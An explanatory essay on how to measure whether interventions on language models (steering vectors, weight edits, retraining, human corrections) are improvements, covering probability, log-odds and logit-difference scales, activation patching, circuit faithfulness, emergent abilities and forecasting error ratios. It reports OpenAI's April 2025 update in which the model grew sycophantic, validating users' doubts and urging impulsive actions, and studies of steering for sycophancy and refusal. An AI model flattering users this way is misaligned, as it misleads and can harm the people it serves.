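# How to measure whether an intervention on a model made it better

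## What has to be decided before an intervention can be called an improvement?

An intervention on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model or its output whose effect someone wants to measure. For example, a company might retrain its chatbot to flatter people less, a researcher might overwrite a fact the model learned, or an editor might fix a machine translation before it is printed. Whoever made the change then usually reports that the result is better. Checking that claim requires a scoring method and a baseline, which is the model or output without the intervention, scored under the same conditions. Much of the disagreement starts with the scoring method, because two careful people can score the same change differently and reach opposite verdicts without either making an arithmetic mistake.

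### How people change a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To pick each token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. The layers use weights, which are numbers that stay fixed once training ends, to compute activations, which are numbers that vary with the text. People can intervene on the weights, the activations, or the text the model produces.

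A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, to make a behaviour more or less likely. One common recipe is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). As Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, describes it, the researcher collects prompts that each come with two opposed answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The researcher records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ for the two answers at a chosen layer, and averages the differences over all N prompts:

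v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

When the model runs, each activation x at that layer becomes x + αv, where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. The weights don't change, and the method usually needs less data than ordinary retraining (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

A weight edit changes a small part of the weights in order to change one fact. The example in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) is "Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", which is false, and usefully so, because the model is unlikely to have given that answer before the edit. The aim, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) defines it, is to store the new fact and leave everything else the model knows alone. One family of methods treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table: the subject of the sentence produces a key k₁, and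 W turns that key into a value that carries the fact. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) gives the update for a method called ROME, where v₁ is the value that carries the new fact:

Ŵ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁)

Multiplying Ŵ by k₁ gives exactly v₁, so the edit stores the new fact. For any other key k, the output shifts by (v₁ − Wk₁) times k₁ᵀk / k₁ᵀk₁, which is zero only if k is at right angles to k₁. The edit can therefore change neighbouring facts too.

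Further training adjusts weights throughout the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure, in which the model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

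In a human correction, a person changes the model's output before anyone uses it, but the model stays the same. The person usually starts from existing output, which complicates the measurement. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) describes annotators who had to work out which patents belong to the same inventor. They could start from a system's own groupings, which biased them towards keeping those groupings unless an error was fairly obvious. A score against their version therefore measured how much of the output people had changed, not exactly how much of it was wrong.

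### Scores, probabilities and finished text

The model's last step gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For a token i with logit zᵢ,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A program either draws the next token according to these probabilities or simply takes the likeliest one, and the process repeats.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, so their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An intervention adds 0.9 to the middle logit. This raises the middle token's probability substantially, from 0.24 to 0.44, but the top token still leads with 0.49, so a program that always picks the most likely token prints the same text as before.

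*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case of this. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, towards myopia, meaning a preference for rewards now over better ones later. The model had to finish a sentence in which a self-described farsighted person chooses between a new car today and a better one in a year. It wrote that it would wait, so judging by the text, the steering had failed. But "immediate" was as likely as "latter" to be the next word, with a probability of 0.39 each, and the words in the top ten that point to the quick reward had a combined probability of about 0.56. Without steering, no word in the top ten clearly pointed that way. The probability of "latter" also rose with steering, from 0.31 to 0.39, so anyone who tracked only that word would have concluded that steering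 made the model more patient.

Many evaluations avoid free text by offering two answers, (A) and (B), and reading the logit of each. Some researchers report the logit difference, which is the logit of the wanted answer minus that of the unwanted one. Raj converts the pair into a probability, exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻)). Reading logits takes little compute and is exact, but it ignores everything else the model might have written, including a refusal to answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the first-token scores of instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) with the answers the same models wrote out, and found that the scores heavily misrepresented the text. Some mismatch is unavoidable when text is sampled, because the sampled word is not always the most likely one. In its theoretical analysis, *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) relates the smallest possible disagreement between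 the two kinds of evaluation to how far the most likely token dominates the others.

### Five choices behind a verdict

FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), written by regulators and industry, recommends that planners of drug trials define in advance the effect they want to estimate. The definition covers the treatment and its alternative, the patient population, the variable to record for each patient, and the summary that turns those records into a comparison. Binette and Reiter adapted this scheme to AI evaluation. For interventions on models, it helps to treat the outcome and its scale as separate choices, which makes five in total: the outcome, its scale, the baseline, the inputs, and the rule that turns many results into one number. The guidance also recommends settling the question before the data and the analysis. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing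 the results can often find one that makes the intervention look good.

The outcome is nearly always a stand-in for something else. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, and distinguished the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claim. For the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. A model could get better at the word problems without getting much better at multi-step mathematical reasoning. Only 53% of the papers they reviewed offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

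The scale has to be decided, because "3% worse" can mean an absolute or a relative loss. If a model answers 30% of questions correctly, losing three percentage points means losing a tenth of its correct answers, while a relative loss of 3% is less than one point. Raj sets limits on how much ability a steered model may lose and states that they are in absolute percentage points. Changes in probability can be measured in points or in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A rise from 1% to 2% is the same size in points as a rise from 50% to 51%, but much larger in log-odds.

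A score for the changed model means little without a baseline, because the original model may already show the behaviour being measured. In the tests by Pres and colleagues, the unsteered model already favoured truthful continuations over false ones, and a researcher without a baseline would have credited all of that truthfulness to the steering vector. Choosing a baseline is harder when several changes ship together. OpenAI often tests small training adjustments separately and then combines them. In an April 2025 update, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model too eager to please. Testing one change against the old model cannot rule out such a combined effect.

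Then there are the inputs. In April 2026 the developer of the Claude models added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. The company later ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction. (The post does not specify whether the 3% is in percentage points.)

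The mix of inputs can matter as much as their range. Binette and Reiter compare two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on a test of following formatting instructions. Llama succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and Mistral on 80%, but on the hard ones Mistral succeeded on 45% and Llama on 36%. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, Mistral scores slightly higher overall, 62.5% to 62%. Llama scores higher once easy questions make up more than about 53% of the test. Evaluators also have to decide whether the verdict applies only to these particular questions or to all questions like them. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work at the US standards institute, calls accuracy on the particular questions benchmark accuracy and accuracy on all similar questions generalized accuracy. It notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in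 generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain because the questions are only a sample.

The last choice is the rule. Here are invented scores out of 100 for three inputs:

| Input | Baseline | With the intervention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| C | 60 | 70 | +10 |

The intervention made no difference if judged by the mean score, which is 40 before and after. It did harm if judged by the median score, which falls from 50 to 30, and it helped if judged by the number of inputs that improved, which is two out of three. Even "the median" is ambiguous, because the median score fell by 20 while the median of the three changes is +10.

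This happens with real data too. In *Better than Average*, Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021) reanalysed 296 evaluations of systems for translation, summarisation and similar tasks, using the mean, the median and a method that, for two systems, amounts to counting the inputs on which each one scores higher. The choice of method changed which system came out best in about 30% of the evaluations. They favour counting, which requires a paired comparison, with the same inputs scored under both conditions. They argue that when the mean and the count disagree, anyone who trusts the mean has to believe that the better system does worse on most inputs.

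That argument seems weaker for interventions. A change that slightly improves nine answers and ruins the tenth wins the count nine to one, but whether it is an improvement depends on what the tenth answer was for. The median can also miss changes among the lowest-rated responses. In an example from *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026), the median rating stays at 3 while the share of responses rated 1 or lower falls from 20% to 10%.

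The mean reflects rare, extreme errors if they are in the sample. Binette and Reiter compared a linear regression with a decision tree at predicting house values in 20,640 Californian census areas. Over all the areas, the regression was far worse, and in a few unusual ones it predicted values of minus several million dollars. Samples of 2,000 areas could easily miss these. In 75% of repeated runs, the regression scored better in cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of the sample it was not trained on.

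### Three claims that people run together

A report that an intervention succeeded can mean that the target score rose, that the intended behaviour changed, or that the model became better suited to its use. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next.

Pres and colleagues used CAA to steer a model towards corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people modify it. The model's score rose, but its behaviour did not become more corrigible. When asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone, with a yes and a no to choose from, the steered model chose yes. When asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

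That is a single prompt, but Raj found something similar on a larger scale, with four open models and seven behaviours. He chose the steering settings on one set of two-choice questions and tested them on fresh ones. Across 109 settings, the probability of the target answer moved in the intended direction by 0.125 on average in the first set and 0.124 in the second. As evidence that the target score rose, this is very good. He then had the models write freely for three of the behaviours, and another language model rated the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which were steered:

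| Behaviour | Steered away | Baseline | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal, if anything, slightly reduced it, and steering either towards or away from hallucination increased it. New questions in the same two-choice format could not have revealed this. Each behaviour had only 24 prompts and nobody checked the ratings against human judgment, so the small differences may be noise. Raj also had to drop 12 of 288 sets of answers because a steered model never stopped writing, and steering may well have done the most damage on those inputs.

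An intervention can change the intended behaviour and still make the model worse for its use, for example through side effects. Ordinary retraining on a new fact often disturbs unrelated knowledge, according to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. The test suite in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) has one metric for the target effect and eleven for side effects. Developers can also measure the effects correctly but choose the wrong trade-off. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to cut waiting times, after internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent and said they preferred higher intelligence by default, so Anthropic reversed the change in April.

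Asking users directly also does not settle whether a model has improved. Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, so no measurement supported their concern. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days because the model was validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The user trial had measured what people liked, and people sometimes like being agreed with.

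## On what scale should a change be measured?

Suppose one intervention raises the probability of the wanted answer from 0.50 to 0.60 on one input, and another raises it from 0.98 to 0.99 on a different input. In points of probability, the change from 0.50 is ten times as large, 10 points against 1. In log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), it is the smaller of the two:

ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.405 − 0 = 0.405

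ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(0.98/0.02) = 4.595 − 3.892 = 0.703

Now imagine two steering vectors tested on both inputs. Vector A helps only input 1, and vector B helps only input 2.

| | Baseline | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on input 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Probability on input 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mean probability | 0.740 | 0.790 | 0.745 |
| Mean log-odds | 1.95 | 2.15 | 2.30 |

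A researcher who reports mean probability will recommend vector A, and one who reports mean log-odds will recommend vector B.

The same reversal can happen with error rates. Suppose the probabilities are the shares of correct answers on two tests of 100 questions each. Vector A cuts the errors on test 1 from 50 to 40, which is 10 percentage points or a fifth of the errors. Vector B cuts the errors on test 2 from 2 to 1, which is 1 point or half of the errors. Averaged over the two tests, A gains 5 points and B gains 0.5, but A removes 10% of errors and B removes 25%. The ranking reverses because the percentages are calculated for each test before averaging. If the tests are pooled, A removes 10 of the 52 errors and B removes 1, so A is ahead again.

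The scales disagree because of the formula that turns logits into probabilities. It implies that the log-odds of token i equal its own logit minus a term that depends only on the other tokens:

ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)) = zᵢ − ln Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all j other than i

Adding 2 to a token's logit always adds 2 to its log-odds, but the effect on its probability depends on the starting probability, p. A small change in the logit changes the probability by about p(1−p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.50 and about 0.02 at 0.98. Adding 2 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises 0.99 only to 0.999.

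If there are only two possible answers, the log-odds of the wanted one equal the logit difference. With a full vocabulary, the logit difference is ln(p⁺/p⁻), the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

### Activation patching

Interpretability researchers have argued about this choice for years, mostly over activation patching, an experiment to find which components of a model matter for an answer. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". In a third run, also on the corrupted prompt, the researcher replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now leans towards "Paris", that component probably carries relevant information. The effect of the patch is the score in the third run minus the score in the second, so it depends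 on which score the researcher uses.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the probability of the right answer with the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. They also varied the corruption, either swapping key words for similar ones or adding random noise to them. One of their tasks was recalling facts, on 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. Meng and colleagues, who developed the ROME editing method, had argued that models process a fact at the last token of its subject ("Tower", in the example). To check this, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of patching at that token by the total effect at the middle tokens of the subject:

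| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With random noise, the metric decided which position looked more important.

The other main task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that make the model noticeably worse at this. With swapped words, Zhang and Nanda found both heads using logit difference but only one using probability. The corrupted model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a fall of about 0.027, and the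 missed head lowered the probability by 0.022. For a single prompt, a fall of that size, from 0.03 to 0.008, would be a large change in log-odds, about −1.3. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was about 0.0005, and they could detect the heads with logit difference but neither of them with probability.

They recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a further reason. A transformer, the usual design of a language model, adds up its components' contributions to produce its output. If a component lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, it raises the logit difference in favour of the other name by 1, whatever the rest of the model does, but its effect on probability depends on the rest of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda admit that this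 is only roughly true, because some components respond to what earlier ones have done.

But Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a serious weakness of logit difference, which is that it rises whether the right answer becomes more likely or the wrong one becomes less likely. Suppose the corrupted model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.90 and "Paris" 0.01, a logit difference of −4.5, and the clean prompt reverses these probabilities, for a difference of +4.5. A patch that broke the model and made all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary equally likely would bring the difference to 0. On the usual scale, where the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run 1, this patch scores 0.5. It appears to restore half of the model's knowledge, but it has lowered the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.00002. A steering vector that only does damage can look successful in the same way on inputs where the model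 initially favored the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking each answer's score separately, which would reveal the damage.

Recent work tends to report several metrics. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the difference in probability for tasks where raw logits can mislead, such as when neighbouring tokens have much of the probability. If "Mary" has a probability of 0.02 and "John" 0.001, the logit difference is 3.0, but the difference in probability is only 0.019 and the model will nearly always output something else. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measures the effect of patches by logit difference, by the confidence level the model outputs, and by the share of trials in which its top answer changes. Using several metrics seems sensible, since computing another one takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

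### When changing the metric does not help

Researchers also use patching to test circuits, small sets of components that supposedly perform a task. They replace the signals outside the circuit and measure how well the circuit still reproduces the model's output, which is called faithfulness. One common score is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that such scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of how researchers replace the signals.

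In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different metric would help. They compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had found for four tasks in pretrained models. They measured how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed less often than the other with the full model's answers on new prompts (or, on one task, got fewer answers right). When they replaced signals with ones from other prompts, this happened for 16.4% of pairs with logit difference, 17.6% with probability difference, and 18.0% with KL divergence, which compares the whole output distributions. The KL figure rose to 27.6% when they replaced the signals with averages, and to 41.2% when they replaced them with zeros. The choice of replacement signals therefore mattered much more here than the choice of metric.

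There are two reasons to treat these rates with caution. The test of which circuit is better uses signals from other prompts, which favours that kind of replacement. It also counts matching answers, and a smooth score need not rank circuits in the same order as a count. Still, in 100 selected cases where the score persistently ranked the worse circuit higher, putting back some of the original model's signals corrected the ranking in 96. What researchers keep intact can matter even more than what they replace. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a circuit's accuracy could look up to 85 percentage points higher if they kept every outgoing connection of its components, instead of only the connections the search had selected.

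A researcher also has to decide whether a higher score is better. Some components hurt performance, so a circuit that omits them can beat the full model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of research, therefore uses two metrics, one for how well circuits perform and one for how far they are from the full model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the distance metric penalises methods for finding harmful components and including them in the circuit. The distance metric seems defensible to me only for explaining the model as it is, and the performance metric only for trying to improve it.

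### Preference or frequency?

Log-odds are a good scale for measuring how strongly an intervention pushes the model towards an answer, since a push doesn't look smaller just because the model was already nearly certain. They also make it easier to compare inputs with different starting probabilities, though the push itself can differ between inputs, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports for steering.

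Log-odds are a poor guide to what users will see. Suppose a million conversations are split evenly between inputs 1 and 2 in the imaginary test. Vector A adds 50,000 wanted answers and vector B adds 5,000. The developer should choose A, unless failures on input 2 are much more serious. Mean log-odds also can't be converted to a frequency. The baseline mean of 1.95 corresponds to a probability of 87.5%, but the model gives the wanted answer in only 74% of these conversations.

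Log-odds can also exaggerate changes in probability near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.9999 to 0.99999 is 2.30 in log-odds, more than a rise from 0.50 to 0.90, so a few inputs with changes like this can dominate a mean. KL divergence, which also uses logarithms, has a similar problem. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found it unstable in a model whose answer probabilities had been pushed close to 1 by reinforcement learning, and large values partly reflected that instability.

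Percentage points are too coarse for measuring rare but serious behaviours. If the rate of harmful answers rises from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 1,000, the change is only 0.09 percentage points, which looks negligible in a table. The expected count is easier to judge, since over ten million conversations it rises from 1,000 harmful answers to 10,000.

All of this assumes that the program samples from the model's probabilities and doesn't simply take the likeliest token.

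### All-or-nothing scores

Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed how this can make steady progress look sudden. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1−p). For five tokens:

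| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.70 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.80 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 1.00 | 0.0 | 100% |

Each step removes half a wrong token, but the first adds 5 points of accuracy and the last adds 41. (Tokens aren't really independent, which the paper acknowledges.)

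The paper replied to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which described abilities that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolation. A well-known example is adding three-digit numbers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier work in which accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

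Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 family by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that need fixing, and the sudden jumps became smooth improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance, which the shorter test was too coarse to show. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that awards a point if the model gives the right option the highest probability. The jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

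The replacement metric, token edit distance, is smooth, but a smooth metric is of little use if it doesn't measure what people care about. Berti and colleagues point out that answering 2724 instead of 9724 counts as an error of only one token, although the answer is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and correlated only weakly with exact match.

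Other replies found jumps that remain under a smooth metric. According to Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues still saw them with the Brier score, and Gu and colleagues saw them in validation loss when they trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, each from a different random starting point. Near the critical size, the runs split into a successful group and a failing group, and the chance of success rose smoothly with size. A single run per size could therefore show a jump or a smooth curve, depending on luck. By contrast, Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across thousands of public models. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. It is probably fair to conclude that some jumps are real, but that a jump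 in accuracy alone is weak evidence of a jump in the model.

The same arithmetic applies to interventions. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. An intervention that raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.50 to 0.60 raises the success rate from about 1 in a million to 1 in 27,000, so any ordinary test will show zero before and after. An intervention that raises the chance from 0.90 to 0.95, half as large an increase, raises the success rate from 12% to 36%. Partial credit is better for detecting whether an intervention had any effect, but a user who needs the whole answer should care about the whole-answer score. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar distinction for patching, preferring continuous metrics when searching for components and considering accuracy a good fit for confirming a finished explanation.

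### Errors in real units

When a model predicts quantities such as sales, its errors are in the same units as those quantities, and larger quantities usually have larger errors. Squaring the errors makes the imbalance much worse. Suppose a warehouse's forecast for one popular product is off by 1,000 units, and its forecasts for 100 minor products are off by 5 units each. The squared errors add up to 1,000,000 + 100 × 25 = 1,002,500. Making all 100 minor forecasts perfect would remove 2,500 from that sum. Reducing the popular product's error by 1%, to 990 units, would remove 19,900, so it would lower mean squared error about eight times as much.

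The M-competition compared forecasting methods on 1,001 data series. According to *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992), in 1986 Zellner declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error. Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and showed that five series dominated the rankings by that measure, while the other 996 had little effect. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) also found that good performance on mean squared error came solely from a small number of the series, because of their scale.

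Rankings that depend on so few series don't hold up well on new data. Armstrong and Collopy ranked 11 to 13 forecasting methods separately on five sets of series. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.20 when they used root mean squared error and 0.70 when they counted how often each method beat a forecast of no change. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) warn in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that dividing each series by its own mean doesn't reliably fix the problem, because a series with a strong trend can still have recent values far above its mean. Dividing a method's error by a baseline's error removes the units altogether but introduces other problems.

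*Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) includes "do not use Mean Square Error" in a checklist of 32 principles. This advice helps in deciding which method is generally more accurate, which a company may not care about. Armstrong and Collopy concede that errors in real units are more useful for decisions than percentage errors, since a warehouse loses money through extra stock and missed sales. If costs add up across products, popular products should count for more.

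However, a product should count in proportion to what its errors cost, so squaring the errors is right only if an error twice as large costs four times as much. If every misjudged unit costs the same, the warehouse should add up the absolute errors, which come to 1,500 units. Perfecting the 100 minor forecasts then reduces the total by 500 units, while the 1% improvement to the popular product's forecast reduces it by 10.

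## How do relative error measures work, and how should they be averaged?

To compare errors on products that sell in very different quantities, forecasters divide each error by something on a similar scale, such as the actual sales or the error of a baseline forecast. They have tried many such ratios, but most of the newer ones fixed one problem while keeping or creating another. AI researchers now use similar ratios and run into the same problems.

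### From percentages to ratios

Let Y be the actual sales, F the forecast and e = Y − F the error. The absolute percentage error is 100 × |e| / Y. The mean absolute percentage error, MAPE, averages it over all products and months:

MAPE = mean of 100 × |e| / Y

Dividing each error by actual sales removes the units, but the result is undefined for any month in which nothing sold, and months with very low sales can dominate the average. A forecast of 10 for a product that sold 1 is off by 900%, while a forecast of 1 for a product that sold 10 is also off by 9 units but only 90%. No forecast can be more than 100% too low unless it is negative, so low forecasts tend to get better scores. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, repeat an example by Kolassa and Schutz in which sales are equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 50. A forecast of 30 misses by 10 units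 on average and a forecast of 22 by 11.6, but the forecast of 22 has the lower mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), 38% compared with 44%.

MAPE is therefore biased against upward corrections to forecasts. Suppose the software predicts 100 units for each of two months, a manager raises both forecasts to 200, and sales turn out to be 200 and then 100. The manager removes an error of 100 units in the first month and adds one of the same size in the second, yet MAPE doubles from 25% to 50%. If the software had predicted 200 both times and the manager had cut both forecasts to 100, the total error would again be unchanged, but MAPE would halve from 50% to 25%. Davydenko and Fildes found this bias in a manufacturer's sales data, where the managers' corrections improved accuracy by some measures and worsened it by others.

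MdAPE is the median of the absolute percentage errors, so a few absurd percentages can't distort it, but it also misses large errors that are real. Suppose a correction changes five percentage errors from 10, 20, 25, 40 and 60 to 5, 10, 20, 80 and 300. MdAPE improves from 25% to 20%, while MAPE worsens from 31% to 83%. A common compromise is to discard the most extreme few percent of errors and average the rest. Davydenko and Fildes object that the amount to discard is a subjective choice, and that discarding values from such a lopsided distribution biases the mean.

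Other measures divide by the baseline's error instead of by sales. The relative absolute error of a forecast is r = |e| / |e_b|, where e_b is the baseline's error for the same product and month. GMRAE is the geometric mean of these ratios. To get it, multiply all n ratios and take the nth root, or equivalently average their logarithms:

GMRAE = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n) = exp(mean of ln r)

Perfect forecasts cause trouble here, although low sales no longer do. If the baseline is exactly right, r is undefined, and if the new forecast is exactly right, the whole product is zero. Both happen because sales come in whole units, and analysts have to leave those cases out, which is an odd way to judge a forecaster because it removes the perfect forecasts.

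GMRAE can also make a method look good if it is usually very close and occasionally far off. Suppose the baseline misses by 20 units twice, and the new method misses by 1 and then by 100. GMRAE is √(0.05 × 5) = 0.5, which looks like a halving of the error, although the average miss rose from 20 units to 50.5. Davydenko and Fildes give a more formal example. Method A's errors follow a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell curve on which extreme values are fairly common. The errors of method B, the baseline, follow a normal distribution. When both have a variance of 3, their root mean squared errors are equal, but GMRAE is 0.69, apparently a 31% improvement. When B's variance is 2.5, B has the lower root mean squared error, but A still looks better by GMRAE, at 0.76. The example is a weaker objection for someone who cares about absolute errors, because A's mean absolute error is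 lower in both cases. Even so, GMRAE overstates the improvement in the first case, where A's mean absolute error is only 20% lower.

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in 2006. It divides each error by the baseline's average absolute error on that product, MAE_b, so a single perfect baseline forecast doesn't cause division by zero. Their baseline is the naive forecast that next month's sales will equal this month's.

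MASE = mean of |e| / MAE_b

Davydenko and Fildes show that this amounts to calculating one ratio per product, rᵢ = MAEᵢ / MAE_bᵢ, and taking the arithmetic mean, weighted by the number of forecasts nᵢ for each product:

MASE = Σ nᵢrᵢ / Σ nᵢ

A product with a short history can have a tiny baseline error by luck, and its ratio may then swamp the rest.

Their own measure, AvgRelMAE, also starts from one ratio per product. Here rᵢ is the mean absolute error after the correction divided by the mean absolute error before it, and the average is geometric:

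AvgRelMAE = exp(Σ nᵢ ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ)

An AvgRelMAE of 0.90 means that errors fell by 10% on average. Perfect forecasts can stay in, as long as no product's forecasts are all perfect. Within each product, large misses count in proportion to their size, because the errors are first averaged in the ordinary way. This requires several forecasts per product. With only one each, AvgRelMAE is the same as GMRAE and has the same bias, which became negligible in experiments by Davydenko and Fildes when there were more than four. To check whether an improvement could be chance, *Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016) suggests testing whether the values nᵢ ln rᵢ centre on zero.

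### One half and two

MASE and AvgRelMAE differ mainly in the kind of average they use, which can be enough to reverse the conclusion about whether an intervention helped. Suppose the baseline's errors are 20 units on one product and 10 on another, and a correction changes them to 10 and 20. The ratios of corrected error to baseline error are then 1/2 and 2.

Arithmetic mean: (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25

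Geometric mean: √(0.5 × 2) = 1

The arithmetic mean implies that the correction made errors 25% larger, so the company should go back to the original forecasts. But if the corrected forecasts are the baseline, the ratios are 2 and 1/2, which also average 1.25, so going back would also appear to make errors 25% larger.

To see why, take two errors A and B, where A is larger. An intervention that reduces the error from A to B has a ratio of B/A, and one that increases it from B to A has a ratio of A/B. Their distances from 1 are:

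Reward for the improvement: 1 − B/A = (A − B)/A

Penalty for the harm: A/B − 1 = (A − B)/B

The reward and the penalty have the same numerator, but the penalty has the smaller denominator, so it is A/B times as large as the reward. Halving an error gives a reward of 0.5, while doubling it gives a penalty of 1. For a tenfold change, the reward is 0.9 and the penalty is 9. The reward can never exceed 1, but the penalty has no upper limit. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the errors removes the asymmetry because ln(B/A) = −ln(A/B).

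Averaging error ratios with the arithmetic mean makes erratic interventions look harmful even if they do no harm on balance. If a correction multiplies half the errors by 1.5 and divides the other half by 1.5, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1 but the arithmetic mean is 1.08. A MASE slightly above 1 therefore doesn't show that the baseline was better.

### Does the choice of baseline change the ranking?

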